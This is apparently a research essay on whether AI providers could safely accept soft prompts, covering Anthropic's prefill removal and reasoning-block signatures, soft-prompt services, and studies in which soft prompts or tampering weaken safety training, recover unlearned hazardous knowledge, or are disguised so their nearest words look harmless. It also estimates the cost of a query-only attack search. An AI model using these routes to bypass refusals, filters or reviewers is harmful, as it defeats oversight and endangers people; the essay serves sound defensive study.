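| Former use of prefill | What Anthropic recommends instead |
|---|---|
| Forcing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, a feature that holds the answer to a fixed schema |
| Choosing one label from a list | Structured outputs, or a tool whose input must be one of the labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, plus software that deletes any introduction that slips through |
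| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clear request, since newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A new message that quotes the end of the answer and asks the model to carry on |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages, or context that the model fetches with tools |

For structured data, a schema is probably better than the prefilled opening bracket it replaced, because it governs the whole answer and not just the first character. In most of the other cases, customers now have to rely on an instruction to begin the answer a certain way, which usually works but can fail, whereas prefilled words were certain to begin it. Customers also lost their own remedy for mistaken refusals and now depend on Anthropic to avoid them. It helps that Anthropic reported fewer excessive refusals from Opus 4.6 than from other recent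 Claude models in the system card, although it did the measuring itself.

One replacement was to force the model to call a tool, which ensured that it returned a label. Anthropic has since dropped forced tool calls on Claude Opus 5.5 and told developers to explain in the prompt when a tool applies. Strict schemas and structured outputs remained available. Anthropic gave no reason for the change in that guidance.

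Some developers found the transition abrupt. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a software developer writing as ProAndMax complained that there had been no deprecation period and that people with prefills throughout their code had no quick fix. The developer's own fix was a program that turned each prefill into an instruction to start the answer that way, which kept old code running but no longer guaranteed how the answer would start. In *Bug*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reported that Claude sessions worked for a while and then failed with the prefill error, after using 130 credits. The user suspected that the tool had begun sending requests that ended with one of the model's own messages. Two complaints are too few to tell how many customers had trouble, but they show how removing a feature can break software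 for users who never chose to rely on it.

Even with prefill removed, a customer can still send a made-up conversation in which the model appears to have cooperated with harmful requests, and then ask for more. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 still vulnerable to this, though less than other models, and described the technique as weaker than prefill. Blocking it completely would disrupt ordinary applications, which have to send back the earlier conversation with each request. So Anthropic removed only prefill, which customers could mostly replace.

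That reasoning favours refusing soft prompts. Anthropic withdrew prefill after seeing misuse, even though it was readable and had many users. Soft prompts aren't readable, and almost no one uses them on commercial models, so few customers would object to a refusal. Accepting unrestricted vectors could also let customers bring prefill back, because the special tokens that mark where the customer's message ends and the model's answer begins have embeddings like any other token. A provider that had removed prefill would have to prevent this.

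The comparison is limited because Anthropic had seen customers misuse prefill before it acted. No provider has a similar record of misuse for soft prompts, so a provider that refuses them is acting on the misuse it expects. It could decide that this is reason enough to refuse them on its best model, and still try them on a weaker one to see whether customers misuse them.

### Unreadable content that the provider made itself

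Anthropic, like OpenAI, returns its models' reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks for them to send back on the next turn. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Anthropic began to check that nothing before a returned block had changed.

Each block carries a signature that the server uses to compare the current conversation with the one that produced the block. Anthropic allows a customer to add new messages at the end, but the block becomes invalid if the customer edits an earlier message, rewrites the system prompt or changes the set of available tools. It also becomes invalid if a web link to an image now returns a different file. The server then rejects the request, unless the customer has chosen to have invalid blocks removed so that the model answers without them.

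Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A user could get Claude to print the reasoning inside an encrypted block by changing the conversation around it. Anthropic says that people carry out distillation on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that a model trained this way can gain the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. The company's developer documentation says the check is also meant to stop people from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under hostile ones.

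Anthropic acknowledges that editing a conversation has legitimate uses. Many applications summarise old messages to save space, or insert a reminder and delete it a turn later, and the check breaks both patterns. This time the company supplied replacements along with the restriction, including reminders that expire automatically. It also applied the rule first to new accounts, where it said it saw most of the abuse.

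Anthropic has been slow to remove the exemption for older accounts. With Fable 5.1, it announced that later models would enforce the check for all users. According to its current list, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do so, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 still exempt accounts that existed before 31 August 2026. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it fits the premise that interfaces are hard to withdraw. Customers had built on the freedom to edit, and Anthropic let many of them keep it even though it considered this a route for large-scale abuse.

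A provider could use the same kind of check for soft prompts it trained for customers. It could sign each vector, record which model and account it belongs to, and reject it if it came back altered. On some models, Anthropic already limits a reasoning block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. Recording the model would also prevent a soft prompt from running unnoticed on new weights that change its effect.

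A signature would be much less useful for a vector that someone made elsewhere. The provider could sign the file on arrival, but the signature would prove only who uploaded it and that it hadn't changed since, not what the vector does. A provider could therefore accept only the soft prompts that it trained, as a middle option between accepting all of them and refusing all of them.

### Soft prompts that the provider trains

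At least two companies have sold soft prompts to ordinary customers. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with a language model, called them "modules". Its glossary for new users, *用語集*, lists "Soft Prompts" as another name for modules.

According to NovelAI's *Modules At a Glance*, users uploaded plain text files, such as their own stories or a favourite author's work, and picked the model that the module was for. The software cut the text into pieces of 256 tokens and shuffled them. Training on one piece counted as one step and cost one unit of the service's currency, so one pass through a 100,000-token text took 391 steps. The job waited in a queue until a server was free, and users could watch a graph of the model's error during training. The finished module made the model's writing more like the uploaded text.

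NovelAI also warned users that a module could learn unintended associations. If a character called Mr. Brown always carried a briefcase in the training text, the module might bring in Mr. Brown whenever a briefcase appeared. The module's creator could find the cause in the training text, but someone with only the finished file could at most notice the odd behaviour and guess why it happened.

This mattered because users could download a module as a file, share it, and import files from others. NovelAI even explained how to open the file in a text editor, change its picture or display mode, and load it again. So although NovelAI did the training, it also accepted files that had been shared between strangers, and it let users change at least those settings. A provider that wants the security of training soft prompts itself has to keep the vectors on its servers or check them when users upload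 them.

NovelAI later stopped training new modules. NovelAI's *Modules* calls them a legacy tool and says that existing ones still work on two older models, Sigurd and Euterpe, but gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. Safety seems an unlikely reason, because NovelAI ended the training, which it controlled, but still loads module files from other people, which is riskier. It even suggests a Discord server where users might find some. Maintenance is a more natural guess, because a module worked only on the model it was trained for. Each new model would have needed its own training service, and users would have had to remake their modules.

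IBM's version was for businesses. Customers of its watsonx.ai platform use Tuning Studio, which trains the vectors with gradients, much as Lester and colleagues did. According to IBM, a customer can start with text that the software converts into vectors, or with random values. The customer also chooses how many examples to process at a time, how large each adjustment should be and how many times to go through the whole set.

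IBM calls the result a tuned model, which is a little misleading, since tuning only adds a step that runs before an unchanged model processes the input (IBM, *Methods for tuning foundation models*). Customers can use the service without handling a vector, so its design is more restricted than NovelAI's.

That page already carried IBM's deprecation notice when the company updated it in June 2025. The notice gives no reason, and the same page lists LoRA adapters as a tuning method without a similar warning. Adapters are just as unreadable, so a company worried about unreadable customisation would have had little reason to prefer them. IBM may have decided that one lightweight tuning method was enough.

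These two services show that a provider can train soft prompts for customers who know nothing about gradients. They are poor evidence about danger, because neither company said it retired soft prompts because of misuse, and NovelAI's models were storytelling systems much weaker than today's. They are somewhat better evidence about demand, because the companies would probably have carried soft prompts over to newer models if many paying customers had found them indispensable. The retirements therefore give some support to the premise that most customers can do without soft prompts, though a better version might have attracted more users.

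### Deeper access for vetted researchers

A provider can also restrict who may send vectors. The general idea goes back to Toby Shevlane (2022), who argued in *Structured Access* that developers should give people controlled access to dangerous models, usually over a network, rather than publish the models or withhold them entirely. This is meant to keep the safe uses available. For it to work, the developer has to limit what users do with the model and prevent them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

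Soft prompts make both requirements harder to meet. They don't change the weights, but they give customers a new way to change the model's behaviour and finer control over the queries they might use to study its internals. Shevlane's framework allows different users to have different access, so it doesn't require a provider to refuse soft prompts entirely. A provider could open the interface to a security researcher while keeping it closed to anonymous customers.

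*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving some outside auditors much more than the ability to send queries and read answers, which reveals only the failures that their queries happen to trigger. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model computes its answers, and test how easily fine-tuning changes its behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training methods and the results of the developer's own tests.

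Auditors can examine a model without taking its weights away, which reduces the risk that a developer's secrets will leak. The developer can run the auditor's computations on its own servers and return the results, or invite the auditor to work on its premises, and can add legal agreements to either arrangement. Accepting vectors from an auditor would modestly expand the auditor's access. Returning gradients as well would expand it further and make soft prompts much more useful for testing the model's safeguards.

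In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used several methods that require access to the model's internals, such as changing its activations to see how its behaviour responds. It described the contributions of two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the company Andon Labs, as behavioural assessments. Anthropic also kept prefill for its own automated auditor after taking it away from customers, because it was still somewhat useful for drawing out information about the model. It told the grading model not to treat what prefill produced as a real opportunity for misuse.

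That last decision was reasonable for estimating what customers could do with the model Anthropic was about to sell, but it is less helpful for estimating what would happen if someone stole the weights or if Anthropic later reopened the interface. A provider that refuses soft prompts can likewise leave vectors out of its tests because customers can't send them, or it can test them anyway and learn what risks the refusal prevents. Without those tests, it would have no reason to reconsider the refusal.

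For models with public weights, researchers already have a shared service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University that hosts large open models for researchers who lack the hardware to run them. A researcher writes code that specifies which internal values to read or change, and the software sends those operations to a server, which runs them on the model and returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy of the model, each making temporary changes that don't affect the others.

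This service gives researchers deeper access than a soft prompt would, since they can intervene in the middle of the network as well as at its input. It shows that a host can offer such access, but leaves open whether a company could do so safely with a secret model. The service has no weights to protect, and its users could do the same work privately if they had enough computers.

With a proprietary model, someone also has to decide which researchers to trust. If the provider chooses, it may favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. If it admits anyone with a university address, attackers will try to get one. Anthropic already has a process for deciding researchers' requests, the External Researcher Access Program, through which they can ask to keep using the retired Claude Opus 4.1. The announcement of this option doesn't mention vectors, gradients or activations.

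## Whether soft prompts weaken safety training more easily than text does

People already use ordinary text to get safety-trained models to misbehave, so a provider needs to know how much easier vectors would make it. Yang and colleagues did not test this. The available evidence is theory about what a prefix can do inside a model, and experiments by researchers who had the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted model wouldn't have.

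### What a prefix does inside one attention head

Each layer of a language model runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In one head, let eᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) be the raw score that position i gives to position j, where q is a query, k is a key and d is the length of a key. Let Zᵢ be the sum of these scores over all the text positions. The weight on position j is then aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ/Zᵢ, and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, tᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

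Now put one learned vector s in front of the text, with its own key kₛ and value vₛ. The raw scores between text positions stay the same, but their total grows from Zᵢ to Zᵢ + eᵢₛ. The prefix receives a share αᵢ = eᵢₛ/(Zᵢ + eᵢₛ) of the attention. Each text position's weight becomes eᵢⱼ/(Zᵢ + eᵢₛ), which equals (1 − αᵢ)aᵢⱼ. The new output is therefore

tᵢ′ = αᵢvₛ + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ

The head now produces a weighted mix of its old output and the prefix's value vector. Suppose a word gave 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 40% to another, and the prefix takes half of that attention. The two earlier words now get 30% and 20%, which is still a ratio of three to two. The prefix can reduce the text's influence or shift the output in a chosen direction, but it can't change the relative attention the head gives to the words in the text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) confirmed this on the first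 layer of LLaMA, a Meta language model, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

With several prefix vectors, the push can be any mixture of their values. In practice, the model divided its attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same proportions regardless of the text, so the extra vectors added less freedom than they could have. This may partly explain why Lester and colleagues gained so little from prompts longer than 20 vectors.

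The equation also applies to text prompts, because words placed before a question add keys and values too. At the first layer, a soft prompt's only advantage is that s can be chosen freely, so a search can tune it to push the output in the most useful direction.

A soft prompt can change the attention pattern in later layers, because the first layer has already shifted the text's vectors and the second layer computes its queries and keys from them. In a simplified two-layer model, Petrov and colleagues found that the prefix adds terms to each attention score that depend on one text position at a time, while fine-tuning can also change how two positions interact. Their analysis assumes that the vectors come before the text, and they leave open whether soft prompts placed after it can do more. A provider that wanted to rely on these limits would have to control where customers put their vectors.

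### Bringing out skills and teaching new ones

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes mainly bring out skills a model already has. In one test, they trained a tiny one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix gave 0%, because the model's only attention head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix couldn't change that.

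They trained another small model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each and adding two to each. When nothing indicated which task to do, the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix of ten vectors achieved 93% accuracy on a task the model had not been trained on, sorting the digits and adding one to each, but this only combined two skills the model already had. Counting how often each digit occurred required a new skill, and accuracy with a prefix was 1%.

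A shortage of trainable parameters didn't cause the failure. In a four-layer model, a LoRA adapter scored 92% on the counting task, while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

These are toy models, and a later result by the same researchers seems to contradict the conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. With a number of layers proportional to the sequence length, a prefix can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function. The paper also gives bounds on how long the prefix must be for a given precision.

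The two results are compatible because the theorem requires a model with suitable weights. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) notes that training isn't guaranteed to find such weights or come close to them. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that the proof comes without experiments and doesn't show that the required prefix can be learned in practice. For models whose weights are already fixed, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that there are small datasets a one-layer model can't memorise through prompt tuning, because two of the examples share a token.

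*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested for such limits in trained models, using coin flips. A model learned to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every bias equally likely. Its new task was to predict flips from a mixture of just two coins. Soft prompts consistently improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal. Roughly, this is because an ideal predictor of this kind treats a prompt as earlier flips, which can only concentrate probability around one bias, while the new task needs probability split between two. A soft prompt can push the model into states that no sequence of real flips would produce, which explains the improvement, but in this experiment those states still didn't produce optimal predictions.

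The later theorem means that the 2023 findings can't be a general law about prefixes. How far a soft prompt can reprogram a model depends on the model's trained weights. So no one can cite the toy experiments as proof that soft prompts are harmless, or the theorem as proof that a soft prompt could make a commercial model do anything.

Petrov and colleagues found some direct evidence that vectors can produce a wider range of outputs from a real model than words can. They gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single vector, they got 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively. These counts don't show whether any of the additional continuations were harmful.

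### Why the limit is little comfort

A soft prompt can't teach a model chemistry if it can only bring out what the model has already learned. But a model may have learned chemistry from its original training text and later been trained to refuse certain questions about it. To get answers from such a model, a soft prompt only has to make answering more likely than refusing, which resembles the four-task experiment more than the counting one.

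Petrov and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the success of adversarial text prompts. If prompts can't create new abilities, they reason, then a prompt that gets a harmful answer must be uncovering an ability that safety training only masked. The premise comes from toy models, but it is plausible for large ones. Developers want a model to know enough biology to help a medical student, and much of that knowledge would also help someone with worse aims, so safety training mostly teaches the model when to use what it knows.

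The limit would help if the developer had really removed the dangerous knowledge, for example by leaving it out of the training data. An attacker could then recover it through a soft prompt only by putting it in the prompt, and someone who already has the information gains little by passing it through the model. Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Experiments can test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it.

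### Undoing chat training with a soft prompt

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses soft prompts to measure how close a model is to a given behaviour. Its measure, "conditional distance", is the smallest number of vectors a trained soft prompt needs to bring the model's error on a set of examples down to a target level or below. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is readily available. If it takes hundreds, the behaviour is remote, and if no number works, the model may not be capable of it.

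The measure gave sensible results on simple tasks. With one vector, a model with 70 million weights learned to repeat a single token with an error of 1.81, and a model with 410 million weights did so with an error of 0.158. Performance at chess kept improving until the prompt had several hundred vectors, and even then the models struggled to produce legal moves. If the difference between the two model sizes also holds for behaviour that safety training suppresses, larger models could be easier to steer with a few vectors. But larger models may also have had better safety training, so this isn't a prediction about any particular product.

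As a stand-in for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its developer's rules), Nordby trained soft prompts to make each of two versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, better at predicting ordinary web text. The original version had learned to do this before any training as an assistant, and the other version had been trained for chat. The table shows each version's prediction error, where lower is better, and the difference between the two.

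| Vectors in the soft prompt | Original model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 64 vectors, the chat model's error fell by 0.0407, which means it gave about 4% more probability to the correct next token on average. The original model improved by 0.0249 under the same treatment, so that much of the chat model's improvement probably came from adjusting to a new collection of text rather than from undoing chat training. The remaining 0.0158 is a better estimate of what the soft prompt undid, and it is nearly two-thirds of the original difference between the two versions.

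These numbers are small, but the effect on conversation was more worrying. Nordby reports that the chat model with the soft prompt still held dialogues, but was "far more willing to engage in questionable behavior" as an assistant. The soft prompt was trained only to predict web text, and it weakened the assistant's restraint as a side effect.

This is an impression from sample outputs, since Nordby didn't measure how often the model refused harmful requests. He also didn't look for a text prompt that would have the same effect, so the experiment can't show that vectors work better than words. It tested one small model with much lighter safety training than a commercial product, and showed that a change to the input can reverse part of that model's later training without changing its weights.

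Before opening an interface, a provider could use the same method on its own model, counting how many vectors it takes to get harmful answers before and after safety training. A low count would be a clear warning, but a high count would be weaker evidence of safety, because the search for a soft prompt can fail for reasons unrelated to safety training. With 16 vectors, for example, the 410-million-weight model did worse at repeating a five-token string than a nine-token one, which Nordby attributes to unstable training.

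### Tests that compare text with deeper tampering

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks through text with attacks on a model's internals. They used eight methods to make Llama 3, with eight billion weights, unlearn hazardous biology, and saved several versions from each method. Adding one model from earlier work gave them 65 models in total. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of text attack and six kinds of tampering. One kind of tampering, the closest to a soft prompt, changed the vectors at the input. The others changed activations in a middle layer, removed some weights, or fine-tuned the model.

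Their input-level attack came from *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), which found that optimised input vectors can defeat safety training in open models and recover knowledge the models had supposedly unlearned.

Che and colleagues measured success on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Each attack had to work across many questions with the same altered input, so it couldn't succeed by forcing the right answer to just one. The table shows accuracy for the original model and five of the unlearning methods, along with a score from 0 to 1 for ordinary conversation.

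| Model | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

For most of these methods, the knowledge was still in the model. The best text attack on the version with representation rerouting raised accuracy by only two percentage points, so a developer who tested it only with text might have thought the knowledge was gone. But tampering brought accuracy back to 66%, close to the original model's.

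The tampering column gives the best result from six attacks, and fine-tuning attacks were especially effective. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which a soft prompt can't do. The large difference between the columns therefore shows how much knowledge survives unlearning, but not how much of it a soft prompt alone could recover.

Input-level tampering tended to succeed on the same unlearned models as text attacks, which suggests that vectors and words exploit many of the same weaknesses. The pattern was weaker for a set of private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. Che and colleagues also ran the attacks on nine versions of the model that differed in how they were trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering worked against all the safety methods, but nine models were too few to show whether it tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks.

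Che and colleagues also counted how much computation each search took. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass calculates gradients.

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Text, guided by gradients | 2,560–25,600 | 10–50 |
| Text written and revised by another model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Text chosen partly for how natural it looks to the model | 630 | 0 |
| Vectors at the input | 600 | 600 |

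A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the vector search used as much computation as about 1,800 forward passes. The gradient-guided text searches used between 1.4 and 14 times as much. Having another model write the text used about the same amount as the vector search, and the least demanding text search used just over a third as much. These counts are rough because the length of the text varied between attacks, and a search that uses little computation may still fail. The counts support the claim that vectors are easier to optimise than words when someone has gradients, but they don't show an advantage over every way of finding text.

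### Training a model to resist altered vectors

A provider might try to prepare a model for soft prompts by training it against them. In latent adversarial training, developers make harmful changes to the model's internal vectors during training and teach the model to behave well anyway. They don't need to know which input an attacker would use, because many different inputs could cause the same internal changes.

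The comparison by Che and colleagues shows no sign that latent adversarial training helped with unlearning. The best text attack raised accuracy by eight percentage points for plain RMU (a method that scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text) and by seven for RMU with latent adversarial training. The best tampering attack raised it by 31 and 32 points, respectively. The comparison tested only one implementation on one model, and fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the tampering result. Latent adversarial training could have made the model more resistant to altered input vectors without improving the worst case.

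Representation rerouting trains the model to redirect its internal states on a dangerous topic towards unrelated ones. It resisted text attacks very well and had the best overall unlearning score, which rewards forgetting the dangerous material while keeping other abilities. TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, was the only method in the study that kept accuracy below 40% under every attack, but the model's conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12 and it often had trouble writing fluently. TAR's resistance to attack has little practical value because a provider couldn't sell that model.

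Defences have been hard to compare because researchers tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) counts dozens of defences proposed over the past several years and offers a common set of attacks, with separate scores for harmfulness and usefulness. The usefulness score matters because TAR would look like a success without it. For a provider considering soft prompts, the most useful addition would be a separate result for attacks that use only input vectors. A defence that fails against fine-tuning might still be adequate for a service that never lets customers change weights.

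### What changes when the customer has only queries

Nordby says that his technique needs the model's weights as well as a way to insert embeddings, and that it isn't a realistic attack "unless a model is deployed with a mechanism to allow for this." A provider that accepted soft prompts would give attackers a way to insert embeddings, but they would still lack the weights and so couldn't compute the gradients.

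Without gradients, a soft prompt is much harder to optimize. One backward pass shows how every number in a soft prompt affects the result. A customer changing one number at a time would need 4,096 queries to get the same information about a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Repeating this 600 times, to match the search by Che and colleagues, would take about 2.5 million queries. Black-box tuning needs far fewer because it varies only a few hundred numbers, but its published successes were mostly on simple classification tasks.

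Such a search would cost little. At $1 per million input tokens, 2.5 million requests of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,250. Detection is a bigger problem for the attacker, because the search is easy to notice and the provider could slow down the requests or close the account. An attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, as Anthropic says distillers already do, but that takes organisation and leaves other traces.

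Refusals also provide little information to guide a search. If two vectors produce the same refusal word for word, the customer can't tell which came closer to an answer. Scores for individual tokens would reveal the difference, which is another reason for a provider to return only text.

As a side effect of learning to predict ordinary web text, Nordby's soft prompt loosened the assistant's behaviour. Checking the training data for harmful requests would have found nothing unusual. If the same thing happened on a hosted model, a customer could weaken its safety training by accident, or on purpose without looking suspicious. But Nordby's training used gradients and about 15 million tokens of text, and it is unclear whether a search using only queries would have the same effect. Checking the model's answers once the soft prompt is in use would catch more than checking the search that produced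 it.

An attacker might avoid the search by training a soft prompt on an open model and sending it to a hosted one, but text transfers between models more easily. A sentence found on one model will mean something similar on any other, because both learned from human language. A soft prompt depends on the weights of the model it was trained on, so it would probably be little more than noise to an unrelated model.

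The danger is greater when the hosted model is a modified version of a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes the embeddings only slightly, so a vector trained on the public version may well still work on the modified one. A company that sells a private version of Llama should therefore expect less protection from hiding its weights than one that trained its model from scratch. Che and colleagues tested text prompts found on one model against others, but all their models came from the same Llama model, and they averaged the results with those of direct attacks. Their results therefore don't measure how well attacks transfer between unrelated models.

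Another reason not to apply the laboratory results directly to a hosted service is that the researchers tested a model on its own. An attacker on a large provider's service may also have to get the model's answer past classifiers that check outputs. If a provider has no such classifiers, the model's refusals are most of the protection, and the laboratory results are a closer guide.

The provider could settle much of this by testing its own model. It could give one team text prompts and another soft prompts, with the same harmful requests, number of queries and visible outputs, and compare how often each team gets a useful answer past all the safeguards. A second test, with access to gradients, would show what could happen if someone stole the weights or found a closely related open model. Laboratory attacks with full access suggest that most models would do badly on the second test. They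 are much less informative about the first, which is the test relevant to deciding whether to accept soft prompts from customers.

### Images already provide a nearly continuous input

Comparing soft prompts only with text leaves out images, which OpenAI and Anthropic already accept. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so it takes up three megabytes. That is about 18 times the size of a 20-vector soft prompt for a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Changing one pixel slightly usually changes the model's internal vectors slightly, so an attacker can improve an attack image in small steps, much as with a soft prompt.

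The customer can't choose the resulting vectors freely, though. Typically, an encoder controlled by the provider turns patches of the image into vectors before the language model processes them. Some vectors that a customer could send as a soft prompt may not correspond to any image. The encoder therefore narrows the choice of vectors, but it doesn't rule out harmful ones. An attacker who doesn't have the encoder also can't see which vectors an image produces.

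Providers also have more ways to defend an image input than a soft prompt. They can resize or compress each image before encoding it, which may destroy an adversarial pattern but leaves an ordinary photograph or scanned invoice usable. They could add noise to soft prompts, but this might also stop a legitimate soft prompt from working, and the customer would have no easy way to see why. Providers can also include ordinary and hostile images in safety training because they know what customers' images look like, but they have no comparable collection of customers' soft prompts.

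Having a person look at an image helps catch a forbidden request written on a sign and photographed, but it helps less with the attacks that most resemble soft prompts. Researchers have known for more than a decade that pixel changes too faint for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture. A reviewer might see a harmless photograph of a cat and not know that its pixels also steer the model.

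A provider that accepts images has already taken on part of the risk that critics associate with soft prompts, so it should compare soft prompts with images as well as with text. If its own tests show that altered images get past its safeguards about as often as soft prompts do, refusing soft prompts adds little protection against misuse. If the encoder and image processing stop most of those attacks, accepting soft prompts would allow a kind of attack that the provider had largely blocked.

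## Whether a provider can tell what a soft prompt does

A filter that checks requests for dangerous content takes text as input. It is often a separate model with its own vocabulary and embedding table, so it can't use vectors made for the model it protects. To use such a filter on a soft prompt, a provider would first have to convert the vectors to text. The obvious way is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is nearest, as Lester and colleagues did.

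Translating a soft prompt into its nearest words usually produces nonsense. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a self-published study of Google's Gemma 3, lists the nearest words for a soft prompt that made the model's answers concise. They were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". Even these words were nearly unrelated to the soft prompt. Each had a similarity to it of about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

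*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that word embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so most vectors are far from any of them. It also reports that replacing a soft prompt's vectors with the nearest words loses all of its performance gain. A provider could make every soft prompt readable by making this replacement, but customers would then have no reason to send one.

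Rewarding readability during training also did little to help. Patel and colleagues tried it with a method that searches for prompts made of real words, which they used to get a small model to classify film reviews. With no reward for fluency, a five-word prompt reached 81% accuracy. With a small reward, accuracy fell to 71%, and the sample prompt, "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", was still unreadable.

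### A soft prompt that reads as something else

If a soft prompt translates into gibberish, a reviewer can at least tell that the translation has failed. But someone can also train a soft prompt to do one task while its nearest words spell out an unrelated text they chose, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*.

Instead of minimising only the task error ℓ(p), Khashabi and colleagues minimised a sum that also counts the distance between the soft prompt p and the embeddings of a target text t:

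ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − e(t)‖² / L

Here e(t) is the grid of embeddings for the target text, L is the number of vectors, and γ sets how much the distance counts. With γ at zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large γ, the soft prompt would reproduce the target text and do the task badly. They found 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task.

The main experiment used a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For comparison, an unconstrained soft prompt of the same length was trained for each target. The table shows averages over all targets and three random seeds. The last column scores how many words the translation shares with the target, where 100 is a perfect match.

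| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, matched to a target text | Relative drop | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1 |

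Khashabi and colleagues sum this up as a match of at least 94 with a drop of under 2%, and treat the last task as an outlier. When the targets were instructions for other tasks, the drop reached 3.3% on two of the five tasks, which is still small for a prompt whose nearest words completely hide what it does. One soft prompt graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the average for unconstrained prompts, while its nearest words were a line of computer code for keeping a number within a range. The target could even contradict the task, as with an instruction to flip a review's sentiment.

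Making the soft prompt's nearest words describe the task correctly didn't improve its performance. The average drop was 1.6%, about the same as for irrelevant text. The nearest words apparently had no connection with what the soft prompt did.

Khashabi and colleagues offer two reasons why translating a soft prompt into its nearest words can mislead. Each word is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, so infinitely many soft prompts share any given translation. The layers above the input can also turn small differences within such a region into very different behaviour. That would explain why disguising a soft prompt reduced performance less in larger models. On the two-label film reviews, the drop fell from 1.2% in a model with 124 million weights to 0.2% in one with 1.5 billion. The trend covers only four small models on one task, but it gives no reason to expect nearest-word translation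 to work better on today's much larger models.

They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants by merit. The soft prompt discriminates against a minority group, but the company reassures customers by showing them a harmless translation. Customers might test it on a few applications and notice nothing because none came from the affected group. They warn that such translations could "provide a false sense of security". They didn't build such a soft prompt, but their experiment shows that the disguise is possible for classification tasks, so a provider shouldn't treat a soft prompt's nearest words as evidence that it is harmless or harmful.

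### Having a model describe a soft prompt

Khashabi and colleagues left open whether a better method could put a soft prompt into words. Several groups have since claimed at least partial success using the model's own processing of the vectors.

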